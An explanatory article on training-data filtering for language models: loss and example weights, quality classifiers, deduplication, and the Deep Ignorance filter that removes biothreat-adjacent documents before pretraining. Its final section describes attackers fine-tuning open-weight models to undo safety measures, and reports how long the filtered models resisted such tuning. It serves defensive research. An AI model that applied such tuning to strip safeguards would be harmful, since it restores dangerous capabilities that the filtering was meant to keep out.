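# Can an AI system be made unable to learn from harmful or unreliable data? How training-data filters and weights work

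## How a model learns from an example, and what being unable to learn would mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. What the network learns is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training changes. Developers set those numbers by running enormous amounts of text through the network, most of it from the open web, which includes weapons instructions, abuse, spam, rumours and honest mistakes. To keep a model from learning those, developers delete documents, reduce their influence, attach warnings to them, or confine their effect to a part of the network that can later be removed. How close these methods come to making a model unable to learn certain things depends on how a network learns from a single example.

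Training begins with pretraining, a long stage in which the model predicts the next word across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that follows, using a chosen dataset such as legal documents or example answers to instructions.

### Loss, gradient and the weighted update

The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example. The model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word and "that" a probability of 0.08. Training compares these probabilities with the word that actually comes next in the text. The loss measures how badly the model predicted that word. For language models, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss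 is about 2.53.

The training software then works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Together these figures make up the gradient: the direction and size of the parameter change that would raise the loss fastest. Training steps the opposite way. With several examples in a batch, and a weight on each, the rule is:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × sum of (example weight × gradient)

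The step size is a small number that the developer chooses. The example weight multiplies one example's gradient. Ordinary training gives every example a weight of 1, and a weight of 0 means that training ignores the example. (Textbooks often also use "weights" to mean the model's parameters.) *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025) applies example weights in pretraining, using a second model to assign each text its weight.

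Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, write the same update with one weight for each domain, such as mathematics or general knowledge. They point out that weighting an example is equivalent to changing the step size only under the plain rule above. Many optimisers rescale the gradient before taking the step, so with them a weight of 0.5 may not halve an example's effect. A weight of 0 still removes the example from the sum.

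Weighting some training text more heavily can considerably change what a model learns. Li and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, then repeated the run on the same text with double weight on the mathematics. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 27.67 to 38.59, and the score on a general knowledge test rose slightly. Developers can therefore control how strongly text affects learning separately from how much of it the model sees.

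### Where a test of truth or harm could enter

The update rule doesn't check whether an example is true or safe. The "correct" answer in pretraining is only the next word in the corpus, so the gradient is calculated the same way whether a sentence gives the right or wrong boiling point for water. *Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the same textbook, similarly notes that these training algorithms have no way to ensure that what a model generates is true.

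Later stages of training do contain such tests. In preference training, people or other models choose the better of two answers, and in some reinforcement learning a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right. The judgement comes from those people, models or programs, and the update rule follows it even if it is wrong. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a preference example in which the *preferred* answer claims that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies".

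Somebody therefore has to supply the test, and they can apply it in four places. A filter removes a document before training, so its gradient is never added to the sum. An example weight shrinks a document's gradient. A label changes the example itself, for instance by adding a marker that the text after it is unreliable, so the model learns to predict such text when the marker is present. A gradient mask stops chosen examples from changing chosen parameters.

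Filtering can be treated as a form of weighting. *DataFlex* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that treats data selection as weighting in which every weight is 0 or 1. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) divides a filter into a function that scores each document and a rule that acts on the score, such as "keep the document if it scores above 0.9". The function and the rule together determine what counts as bad, and the model trains only on the documents that are kept.

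### Four observations and one doubtful number

A very small model shows what the weights do. Suppose a gauge records a river's highest water level each year for four years, and the readings are 1, 1, 1 and 9 metres. The model has a single parameter, its estimate of the level. The loss for each observation is half the squared gap between the estimate and the observation, so the gradient is the estimate minus the observation.

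Start the estimate at 0 with a step size of 0.1. The four gradients are −1, −1, −1 and −9, which sum to −12, so the estimate moves to 1.2. The next step takes it to 1.92. It settles at 3, where three pulls downward of 2 each cancel one pull upward of 6. That is the ordinary average. In general the estimate settles at the weighted average:

estimate = sum of (weight × observation) ÷ sum of weights

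If the 9 has a weight of 0, the estimate settles at 1. If its weight is 0.1, the estimate settles at (3 + 0.9) ÷ 3.1, or about 1.26.

The four numbers alone don't show whether the 9 came from a broken sensor or a flood. A weight of 0 gave the right answer if the sensor was broken, but if there was a flood, it removed the one observation that mattered for building a flood wall.

The same difficulty arises in larger models. In *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion*, Chiu, Wang and Kominers (2020) argue that there is a trade-off between robustness to wrong labels and recognition of rare classes, because one picture of a bird among many airplanes looks just like a mislabeled airplane. They tested a method that gives less weight to images for which the network assigns no class a high probability, and that gradually replaces the given labels with the network's own predictions. The training set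 had 4,500 airplanes and far fewer automobiles. With 24 or 99 airplanes per automobile, accuracy on automobiles fell steeply once the method began replacing labels, but remained decent under ordinary training. These were image classifiers, not language models, but the same reasoning applies to any method that uses a model's own confidence to judge what is true.

The river example is misleading in one respect, because it has only one parameter for four observations and must compromise between them according to their weights. A large network may have room to fit every observation separately. Suppose the 9 had its own parameter, starting at 0. With a weight of 1 and a step size of 0.1, that parameter comes within 1 per cent of 9 after 44 steps. With a weight of 0.1 it takes 459 steps to get as close, and only a weight of 0 prevents it from ever getting there.

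Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found in experiments that the effect of weighting examples can fade during training. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 photographs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how often a network classified an image as a dog. After 1,000 passes through the data, no clear relation to the weights remained. Removing photographs of one class, by contrast, had a lasting effect. Penalizing large parameter values restored some of the weights' influence. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account of why this influence fades.

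Byrd and Lipton's result is compatible with that of Li and colleagues. The cat and dog networks trained on a small dataset until they classified all of it correctly. A language model in pretraining never comes close to predicting its whole corpus, so training still trades off errors on some examples against errors on others, and the weights affect that tradeoff. Byrd and Lipton also weighted whole classes rather than individual doubtful examples. Still, their finding is a good reason not to treat a small weight as partial deletion, especially in fine-tuning, where a developer may train on a small dataset many times.

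### Harmful, low-quality and low-confidence data

"Bad data" covers at least three kinds of data. Harmful data teaches a model something its developer does not want it to know or do. Low-quality data is text that a model learns little from, such as boilerplate or garbled scans. Low-confidence data contains claims or labels that may well be wrong.

A peer-reviewed paper that correctly explains how to make a virus spread more easily is harmful, but it is well written and well supported. A shop's web page that repeats its opening hours between forty menu links is low-quality, though nobody would be hurt by it or doubt it. A careful astronomy preprint about a signal that one telescope picked up once is low-confidence and neither of the other two. (A spam page selling an invented cancer cure manages to be all three.)

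A tool built for one of these problems may do nothing about another, or make it worse. A quality classifier, which is a small model that scores documents by their resemblance to a reference set, is likely to score the virus paper highly. Confirming the results also has opposite effects on how the two papers should be treated. The preprint deserves full weight if a second telescope finds the signal, but the case for keeping the virus paper out gets stronger if a second laboratory confirms its method.

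In practice, people use these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. Albalak and colleagues treat quality filtering and toxicity filtering as separate subjects and call "high-quality" an ambiguous target. But Jurafsky and Martin include removing adult content under quality filtering.

Recall and precision measure how well a filter finds bad documents. Recall is the share of bad documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are bad. If a corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains 1,000 bad ones, and a filter removes 5,000 documents, 900 of them bad, its recall is 90 per cent and its precision is 18 per cent. The other 100 bad documents stay in the training data, and 4,100 good ones are lost. A stricter threshold will usually remove more of those 100, but also more good documents. When bad documents are rare, even a filter that seldom removes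 a good document can have low precision, because there are so many good documents.

### Three senses of "unable to learn"

In the simplest sense, a model is unable to learn from data that is never used in training. That data contributes no gradient to any update, so the model can learn the content only from other documents or by working it out.

In another sense, a model is unable to learn from data if the data is used in training but cannot change the parameters that the developer keeps. The model may learn from the data in a part of the network that the developer later removes. The claim that it cannot learn from the data then holds only to the extent that the knowledge stayed in that part.

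In the most demanding sense, a model is unable to learn from data if it resists learning even when someone else trains the finished model on that data. That person chooses the examples, the weights and the step size. Leaving a subject out of pretraining does not by itself create this resistance, and text that surprises a model tends to produce larger corrections. For the loss described above, the push on the correct word's score equals 1 minus the probability the model gave that word, so a word with a probability of 0.08 gets a push of 0.92, and a word with a probability of 0.44 gets a push of 0.56.

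None of the three stops a model from using what a user gives it. A model can learn a task or a fact from its prompt without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the model loses what it learned this way when the conversation ends. Until then, a model that never trained on a document may still be able to use it if someone pastes it in or a search tool retrieves it.

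### Four tests for any mechanism

The first question about any such mechanism is who decides what is bad. Common Crawl, the web archive behind many training sets, held around 250 billion pages by late 2023, according to Albalak and colleagues, so a program nearly always makes the decision, and its errors are applied across the training data. Jurafsky and Martin note that toxicity classifiers often flag harmless text in African American English.

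It also matters whether the same information appears elsewhere in the training data. A filter may remove a paper but leave a translation of it, a forum summary, or five separate documents that together contain the method.

Whether anyone can undo the block depends partly on who can train the model further. If a developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone with the hardware can run the update rule again on their own data. If the developer keeps the parameters private, it can control who does further training.

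Lastly, a block also prevents some useful learning, which can be closely related to what the developer wanted to keep out. Jurafsky and Martin cite work by Longpre and colleagues in which models trained on toxicity-filtered text were somewhat less toxic but also worse at detecting toxicity. This is a problem for a developer who wants to use the model as a forum moderator.

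## How quality filters choose pretraining text

Before pretraining starts, developers discard most of the web pages they collect, usually because the text is poor and much less often because it is harmful or false. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the process for a recent language model. The model's developers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Simple rules removed 76 per cent of these, and a check for English removed a further 2.5 per cent of the original pool, which left about 54 billion.

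Quality filtering therefore already keeps models from learning from a very large amount of text, and what the filters measure determines which text is excluded. Suppose a hobbyist's web page explains how to adjust a bicycle brake. It has a navigation menu, a list of tools, twelve paragraphs of instructions, a button for ordering brake pads and a few comments from readers. The page must pass several kinds of filter before a model can train on it.

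### Address, text and language

Pipelines often check a page's address first, because this takes very little computation. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which covers the web data behind the Falcon models, describes a check that uses a blocklist of sites and a score for the address itself. The Olmo 3 pipeline drops pages whose addresses contain banned words or parts of words. Address checking is one of the few steps that can remove a page because of its subject, and a bicycle site is unlikely to trigger it.

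Next, software extracts the readable text from the page's HTML. If the extraction works well, it removes the menu and the order button and keeps the instructions. Common Crawl also supplies plain text, but the RefinedWeb pipeline runs a separate extraction tool on the raw HTML instead.

A small classifier then identifies the page's language. The RefinedWeb pipeline uses the classifier from CCNet, an earlier pipeline. This classifier was trained on Wikipedia to recognise 176 languages by short sequences of characters. It scores the page for each language, and the pipeline drops the page if the highest score is below a threshold.

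The share of documents that a filter removes depends on which filters ran before it. In *OBELICS* (2023), a dataset of web pages with their images, the English filter removed 63.6 per cent of documents. The English filter in the Olmo 3 pipeline removed far less, but it ran after other rules had removed three-quarters of the pages. According to *Olmo 3*, the order of these filters does not affect which pages survive, so running the slowest check last is more efficient.

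### Rules on lines, words and pages

C4, a dataset made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, was filtered with simple rules. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) lists the main ones. The pipeline deletes every line that has fewer than three words or does not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. It deletes a whole page if the page has fewer than five sentences, contains "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, or contains any word on a public blocklist of obscene words. It also deletes any page with less than a 0.99 probability of being in English.

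These rules remove the list of tools from the brake page, because its lines have no full stops, but keep the paragraphs. If even one reader comment contains a swear word on the blocklist, the rules remove the whole page, including the instructions.

The rules for Gopher, a DeepMind language model, check a page's word count, stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") and repeated characters, as *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) summarises them. A page with almost no stop words is probably a list of keywords or product codes. *AboutMe* (2024), which examines how such filters affect English web pages, includes a rule that more than 80 per cent of a page's words must contain at least one letter. In that study, rules on length and repetition removed larger shares of the pages than the letter rule did. The Olmo 3 pipeline deletes lines with too many digits or with stock phrases such as "items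 in cart", then drops any page with almost nothing left.

All of these rules count features of the text, so the brake page would pass even if it told readers to tighten a bolt to twice the safe torque. But a table of correct torque values could lose lines for having too many digits.

Developers often choose the rules by testing them. For FineWeb, a large public web dataset, its developers trained models on the data before and after each processing step and compared the results. This comparison only shows whether a rule improves results on the tests they ran, so a rule can pass while deleting a small category of pages that none of the tests covers.

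### Removing duplicates

Other sites may have copied the brake page. A pipeline cannot compare every document with every other one to find copies, because a billion documents make about 500 million billion pairs. Many pipelines instead use a method called MinHash.

MinHash treats each document as a set of features, such as its words or short runs of words. A hash function turns every feature into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same feature, and the software keeps the smallest number. It then repeats this with other hash functions. For each function, the probability that two documents have the same smallest number is:

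number of features in both documents ÷ number of features in either document

If two versions of the brake page have 100 distinct features in total and share 90 of them, they will match on about 90% of the hash functions. The pipeline can then group documents that match on many hash functions and keep one from each group.

OpenAI used 10 hashes to find and remove near-duplicate documents from the training data for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, which reduced the size of its datasets by 10 per cent on average. The RefinedWeb pipeline also searches for long identical passages in different documents, and drops web addresses that reappear in later crawls.

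Deduplication reduces how strongly a model learns repeated text. If 40 sites carry the same page, one pass through the data adds 40 nearly identical gradients, but only one after deduplication. The effect is similar to giving each copy an example weight of 1/40. Because one copy remains, deduplication alone cannot keep the model from learning what the page says.

### Perplexity

Some pipelines then run a language model over each page to see how predictable the text is. The model is usually small and has trained on trusted text, such as Wikipedia. Perplexity is its average loss turned back into a more readable number:

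perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

The two candidate words in the earlier textbook example had losses of 0.82 and 2.53. A two-word text with these losses has an average loss of about 1.67 and a perplexity of about 5.3, the same as if the model were choosing between 5.3 equally likely words each time. A pipeline can drop pages with high perplexity, such as garbled scans and random strings of keywords.

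A correct page with unusual vocabulary also has high perplexity. The brake page may score worse than a vague article about cycling, because words like "caliper" and "ferrule" are rare. Perplexity scoring uses the loss of a separate model, whereas some methods for reducing the influence of doubtful examples use the loss of the model being trained. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes perplexity scoring as an older method and cites evidence that classifiers work better.

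### Training a quality classifier

A quality classifier learns from two sets of documents. The reference set contains text that the developers consider good. The contrast set is usually a random sample of ordinary web pages.

Nait Saada and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which they also used in their own experiments. They took the same number of documents from each set and used an existing model to convert each document into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for documents with similar content. They then trained a logistic regression, which has one coefficient for each of the 384 numbers:

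score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = constant + sum of (coefficient × number)

Training adjusts the coefficients so that scores are close to 1 for the reference set and close to 0 for the contrast set. The classifier then scores the web pages, and the pipeline keeps a top-scoring fraction, such as 10 per cent. Whether it keeps the brake page therefore depends partly on the scores of the other pages in the crawl.

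The contrast set is a random sample of the web, and nobody has judged its pages to be bad. Some are good, and training lowers their scores along with the rest. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) tried a different contrast set in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*. They trained one classifier in the usual way, then trained a second using pages that the first had placed between the 50th and 75th percentile as the contrast set. These pages were mostly fluent but not very informative. With French text, the change raised a model's average benchmark score from 40.89 to 41.67 per cent. French results varied by about as much when the team changed only the random seed of the classifier's sampling, so the improvement could be noise.

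Two English classifiers have become common starting points. DCLM's classifier uses answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and OpenHermes, a collection of machine-written examples for training assistants. The brake page might score quite well because it explains something step by step.

FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, instead relies on the judgement of a large language model. According to *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026), the model gives sample pages an "educational" score from 0 to 5 by adding points for listed criteria. Running it over the whole web would cost too much, so a much smaller model, with 110 million parameters, learns to predict its scores. The pipeline keeps pages that score above a threshold, commonly 3. The small model also learns any mistakes in the large model's ratings.

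### GPT-3's random threshold

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3's quality filter, which deliberately keeps some low-scoring pages. The filter scores pages with a logistic regression trained to distinguish a reference set of WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of web books from unfiltered Common Crawl. WebText consists of pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of approval from other users, so Reddit users decided to some extent what counted as good text for GPT-3.

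The pipeline kept a document if

a random draw from a Pareto distribution with exponent 9 > 1 − score

"Pareto" is ambiguous here. Draws from the classical Pareto distribution in its standard form are never below 1, so they would nearly always exceed 1 − score and the rule would keep everything. The rule in the paper uses a function from NumPy, a programming library, and the NumPy documentation explains that this function draws from a shifted version that starts at 0. For that version, the probability that a draw exceeds x is (1 + x)^−exponent. Putting in 1 − score for x gives:

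chance of keeping a document = (2 − score)^−exponent

With an exponent of 9, a document with a score of 0 has a 1 in 512 chance (about 0.2 per cent) of being kept. The chance rises to 2.6 per cent at a score of 0.5, 42 per cent at 0.9 and 100 per cent at 1.

Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring documents, but also some unlike the reference set. They chose the exponent of 9 to match the distribution of scores the classifier gave WebText. They found that selecting documents this way lowered the model's loss on a range of texts from outside the training distribution.

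Other developers used the same rule with different exponents. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an 800-gigabyte public dataset, lists the share of Common Crawl documents that the rule would keep at each exponent, using the dataset's own classifier. The dataset's creators chose 3 because it gave them the amount of text they needed.

| | Exponent 1 | Exponent 3 | Exponent 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of keeping a document with score 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.2% |
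| Score 0.5 | 67% | 30% | 2.6% |
| Score 0.9 | 91% | 75% | 42% |
| Share of all documents kept in *The Pile*'s test | 58.9% | 23.9% | 6.0% |

Low-scoring documents can still make up a noticeable share of the filtered data. Suppose a crawl has 900,000 documents with a score of 0, 80,000 with 0.5 and 20,000 with 0.9. GPT-3's rule would keep about 1,760, 2,080 and 8,480 of them, respectively. About one in seven of the documents kept would have a score of 0, the lowest possible.

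This helps if the classifier has underrated unusual but useful pages, but it is a poor way to keep information out. If 1,000 pages contain the same false claim and all score 0, the chance that at least one survives is about 86 per cent. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but it also removes every unusual page that scores below it. OBELICS used a similar classifier but, for simplicity, kept only pages that scored at least 0.5.

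### What the score measures

Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether a classifier finds the web pages most similar to the reference set. They trained language models of 350 million parameters on different fractions of RedPajama-V2, a large web dataset. They repeated the experiment with several reference sets, including OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with model-written answers, and KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-heavy web text. For each model, they measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and loss on the reference set.

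Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, but for every reference set except ARC-Easy itself, the loss on the reference set fell at first and then rose. If the filter worked by making the training text more like the reference set, that loss should have kept falling. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set less well than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

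The reason is in the score. An ideal classifier that has seen equal numbers from both sets gives a document the score

frequency in the reference set ÷ (frequency in the reference set + frequency on the web)

The classifier gives high scores to kinds of documents that are more common in the reference set than on the web. Suppose advice columns make up 60 in every million documents in both. They score 60 ÷ (60 + 60), or 0.5. Worked physics problems make up 20 in every million documents in the reference set but only 1 in every million on the web, so they score 20 ÷ (20 + 1), or about 0.95. A strict filter keeps the physics problems and drops the advice columns, even though the reference set has three times as many advice columns.

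To check this explanation, Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the loss on the top-scoring part fell steadily, while the loss on the bottom-scoring part rose sharply. The classifier was in effect filtering the reference set too. They also compared the classifier with a method that does try to match the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference, that method gave a lower loss on OpenOrca but lower accuracy on the science questions.

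In another experiment, the team used OpenOrca to select the top 20 per cent of the web dataset, which gave them a new reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on this set scored 50.1 per cent. The team then trained a second classifier with the set as its reference, and a model trained on that classifier's top 1 per cent scored 53.8 per cent. Because the new reference set was itself filtered web text, the experiment does not show whether filtered web pages would beat an equally large supply of textbooks.

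A classifier can also learn differences unrelated to quality. Documents in OpenOrca are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on it gave shorter documents higher scores until the researchers selected contrast documents of similar length. Under their proposed definition of quality, training on cleaner text should also make a model better at predicting messier text than training on the messier text does. This mostly held when they created messy data by shuffling the words of some documents, but it did not hold for the quality classifier's rankings.

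Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested whether writing style alone changes a document's score. They took 100,000 random documents from FineWeb and prompted a large language model to rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia.

FineWeb-Edu's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two averages rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. With a threshold of 3, about 6 per cent of documents passed FineWeb-Edu's classifier only after rewriting (the paper's abstract gives 7 per cent). Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

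Part of the increase may be justified, because a clearly organised page can be more educational than a messy one with the same facts. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also acknowledge that the automatic rewriting must have introduced some inaccuracies. But they have separate evidence that the large language model's ratings are too high. Three people rated each of 100 documents by the same criteria as the model, and on average gave 0.77 points less. These documents' scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap for ordinary pages could well be smaller.

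A false claim about brakes may be more likely to pass a quality filter if somebody rewrites it as an encyclopedia article, which is a weakness for a developer who wants to keep false claims out of a model. FineWeb-Edu also gave science pages some of its highest scores, so a strict quality filter would probably increase the proportion of technical text in the training data, including the small part that is dangerous, unless developers add a filter for dangerous material.

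### Benchmark gains and how much to keep

Despite these problems, quality classifiers improve models. Turki and colleagues report that FineWeb-Edu's developers matched the performance of training on 350 billion tokens of raw English text with 10 per cent as many tokens. The same team later tested several model sizes in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026). They adapted the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to many languages, kept the top 10 per cent of text in each, and compared this with text that had gone through rules and deduplication but no quality classifier. The figures are averages over nine benchmark columns, in per cent.

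| Model size | Training on the compared text | No quality classifier | Adapted FineWeb-Edu | Adapted DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | All 100 billion tokens | 38.52 | 41.41 | 40.87 |
| 3 billion | Final 50 billion tokens | 44.00 | 45.01 | 45.28 |
| 8 billion | Final 63 billion tokens | 52.85 | 53.19 | 53.44 |

The larger models in the table gained less, but this is weak evidence that size reduces the benefit. The smallest model trained on the selected text from the start, whereas the largest had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, so the text being compared made up less than 1 per cent of its training.

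The averages also hide large differences between tests. For the smallest model, the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier raised the score on ARC's science questions from 38.80 to 48.97. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a description of an everyday situation, the score rose only from 54.34 to 54.69. A filter that selects educational text helps most on tests that look like school exams. Nait Saada and colleagues likewise found that no reference set was best for all tasks. In their experiments, filtering with a collection of mathematical web pages improved accuracy on science questions up to a point, but the strictest setting reduced it.

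How much text to keep depends first on how much is available. If a developer has 1 trillion tokens and keeps 10 per cent, a training run of 1 trillion tokens must go through the remaining text ten times. Many comparisons of filters leave out this repetition. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) compares GPT-3's rule at different exponents, but every filtered dataset was 40 gigabytes, so the stricter settings used more raw text. Nait Saada and colleagues also kept enough text in every experiment to avoid repetition, so their results show the effect of selection when text is plentiful.

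Turki and colleagues tested how the share of text a filter keeps affects a model's scores. They trained models of 1 billion parameters on about 103 billion tokens. In French, where text is plentiful, keeping 15 per cent instead of 10 raised the average score from 40.64 to 42.09. In Spanish the same change raised it from 38.55 to 38.97. In Arabic they normally kept 56 per cent, and the average was 37.58. Keeping only 10 per cent and repeating it ten times lowered the average to 37.00, and keeping 20 per cent with five repeats lowered it to 37.10. These drops are small, but they are larger than the change of about 0.3 that came from using a different random seed.

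It is less clear whether the best fraction also depends on computing power. As training runs get longer, they eventually use up the selected text, and the developer has to accept either more repetition or lower-scoring pages. When repetition was not an issue, Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear relation between computing power and the best fraction after allowing for noise. Mizrahi and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2025, using a method that selects text by its closeness to the target tests. Nait Saada and colleagues think the results probably differ because the earlier conclusions rely on extrapolation.

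### Classifiers carried across languages

Many languages have too little trusted text to train a separate classifier. Turki and colleagues trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic documents, then applied it to web pages in French, a language not in its training data. It ranked the pages in nearly the same order as a classifier trained on French, with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order.

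A model trained on the French pages that the Nordic classifier selected had an average benchmark score of 41.51 per cent, compared with 40.89 per cent for the French classifier and 39.54 per cent for no quality classifier. French results varied by 0.8 points with the random seed, so the 0.62-point lead over the French classifier may not be real. The 1.97-point lead over unfiltered text is larger than that variation.

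A classifier trained on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan agreed less well with the French one (correlation 0.71). Turki and colleagues suggest that it learned grammatical patterns from these related languages that do not quite fit French. But its reference set also differed from the Nordic classifier's, so the languages may not be the cause of the lower agreement.

They leave open why the transfer works. The classifiers may detect dense, coherent writing in any language, or they may detect Wikipedia's formatting and the templates of instruction datasets, which are similar across languages. The second explanation would fit what Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found in English.

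Sabolčec and colleagues instead had a language model translate about 5 million web documents from 100 languages into English, and scored the translations with the existing English classifiers. They then trained a small network to predict each score from an embedding of the original text. The trained network works without translation and can score languages that were missing from its training. In most of the languages they checked outside the original 100, its scores agreed to some extent with ratings from large language models.

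A filter based on English standards of quality could remove text about other cultures. Sabolčec and colleagues checked for this by testing the 8-billion-parameter models on CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs and everyday life in different countries. The model scored 57.6 per cent before the final stage of training. It scored 61.6 per cent after training on text chosen by the multilingual classifier, and 59.3 per cent when the classifier had been trained only on English. On the questions about France, the score fell from 64.3 to 57.1 per cent with both versions of the classifier, but one country's questions are only a small part of the test.

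## Filtering out dangerous knowledge before training

Quality filters may well keep a clear technical page about a dangerous subject, so developers who want to keep such pages out of pretraining need a separate filter for the subject itself. Most published experiments concern biology or chemistry that could help someone make a weapon. Researchers measure the results with harmless stand-ins for that knowledge, such as exam questions on related laboratory techniques.

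### Why rare documents are hard to filter

Suppose a corpus has 500 million documents and 1 in 10,000 of them is harmful, which makes 50,000. A filter has a recall of 95 per cent and wrongly removes 1 per cent of harmless documents. It catches 47,500 harmful documents and leaves 2,500 in the training data. It also deletes 1 per cent of the 499,950,000 harmless documents, or about 5 million. Its precision is therefore

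47,500 ÷ (47,500 + 4,999,500) = 0.94 per cent

The filter deletes about 105 harmless documents for every harmful one it removes. These five million harmless documents are only 1 per cent of the corpus, but they would not be spread evenly across subjects. If the corpus has 20 million documents on biology and medicine, and nearly all the filter's mistakes fall there, the model loses about a quarter of that text.

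A second filter can check the documents that the first one flagged. The table shows what happens if the second filter has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

| | One filter | Second filter checks the first |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 47,500 | 45,125 |
| Harmful documents left in | 2,500 | 4,875 |
| Harmless documents removed | 4,999,500 | 49,995 |
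| Precision | 0.94% | 47% |

The second check keeps almost all the harmless documents from being removed, but it also lets through nearly twice as many harmful ones. Real filters tend to make mistakes on the same documents, so the actual figures would probably lie between the two columns.

### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) built a two-stage filter of this kind and trained language models from scratch on the remaining data. They wanted to protect open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further.

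The researchers targeted the knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Subject experts wrote its four-choice questions about biological processes and laboratory techniques. The questions are harmless, but they cover subjects close to dangerous ones, so a model that does badly on them probably also knows little about the dangerous material. The benchmark comes with 24,453 documents on the same subjects.

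The first stage is a blocklist. A large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, picked out key terms from the 24,453 documents, and software searched every training document for them. Documents with two or more of these terms went on to the second stage. About 92 per cent of pretraining documents had fewer and needed no further checks.

The second stage is a classifier. The team fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small existing language model, on 198,184 labelled examples of target documents, ordinary biology and general text. The classifier estimates the probability that each flagged document is on target, and the pipeline removes documents that score above a threshold. A hospital leaflet that asks visitors to cover their coughs might contain two terms from the blocklist, but the classifier should then return it to the training data.

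The classifier used about 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the language model. The figure is this low because a word search, which needs no neural network, left fewer than one document in ten for the classifier to process. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips.

In the main experiments, however, the team filtered the pretraining text with the blocklist alone, which removed 8.42 per cent of documents. They used the classifier only for some of the text in annealing, a short final stage of pretraining that contains more high-quality and specialised text. The "strong filter" used only the blocklist at this stage too, and removed 9.36 per cent of annealing documents. The "weak filter" removed 4.96 per cent because it added the classifier, which cleared 47 per cent of the documents that the blocklist had flagged. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove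 too much rather than too little, so that few target documents would get through.

They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on unfiltered, weakly filtered and strongly filtered text, using 550 billion tokens for each model. The filtered models had less text available, so they trained on a small part of it twice.

### Scores on biology and on everything else

Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate what a model knows. In an earlier, longer version of their paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore used two stricter versions of the test. The first drops every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which leaves 868 questions. The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the choices side by side. Software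 measures how well the model predicts each answer, adjusts for length, and counts the answer it predicts best as its choice.

The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on the test without visible choices. On the test with choices, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as the team had hoped, but higher than models protected by circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when an unwanted subject comes up. The filtered models may have learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions that work without knowing the biology.

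Filtering had only minor effects on general ability, as measured by tests of commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension, school and college biology, and 53 academic subjects outside biology. But the models were fairly weak even without filtering. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the original WMDP-Bio questions, and spent the rest of its computing budget on more filtering experiments.

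### Training the knowledge back in

According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can undo earlier safeguards for open-weight models with several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. The researchers tested their own filtered models by fine-tuning them on two passes through the WMDP document collection, a total of 305 million tokens. This took about 10,000 steps and around 17 hours on two H200 chips. The models resisted the fine-tuning for the whole run, more than ten times as long as the best methods applied to finished models.

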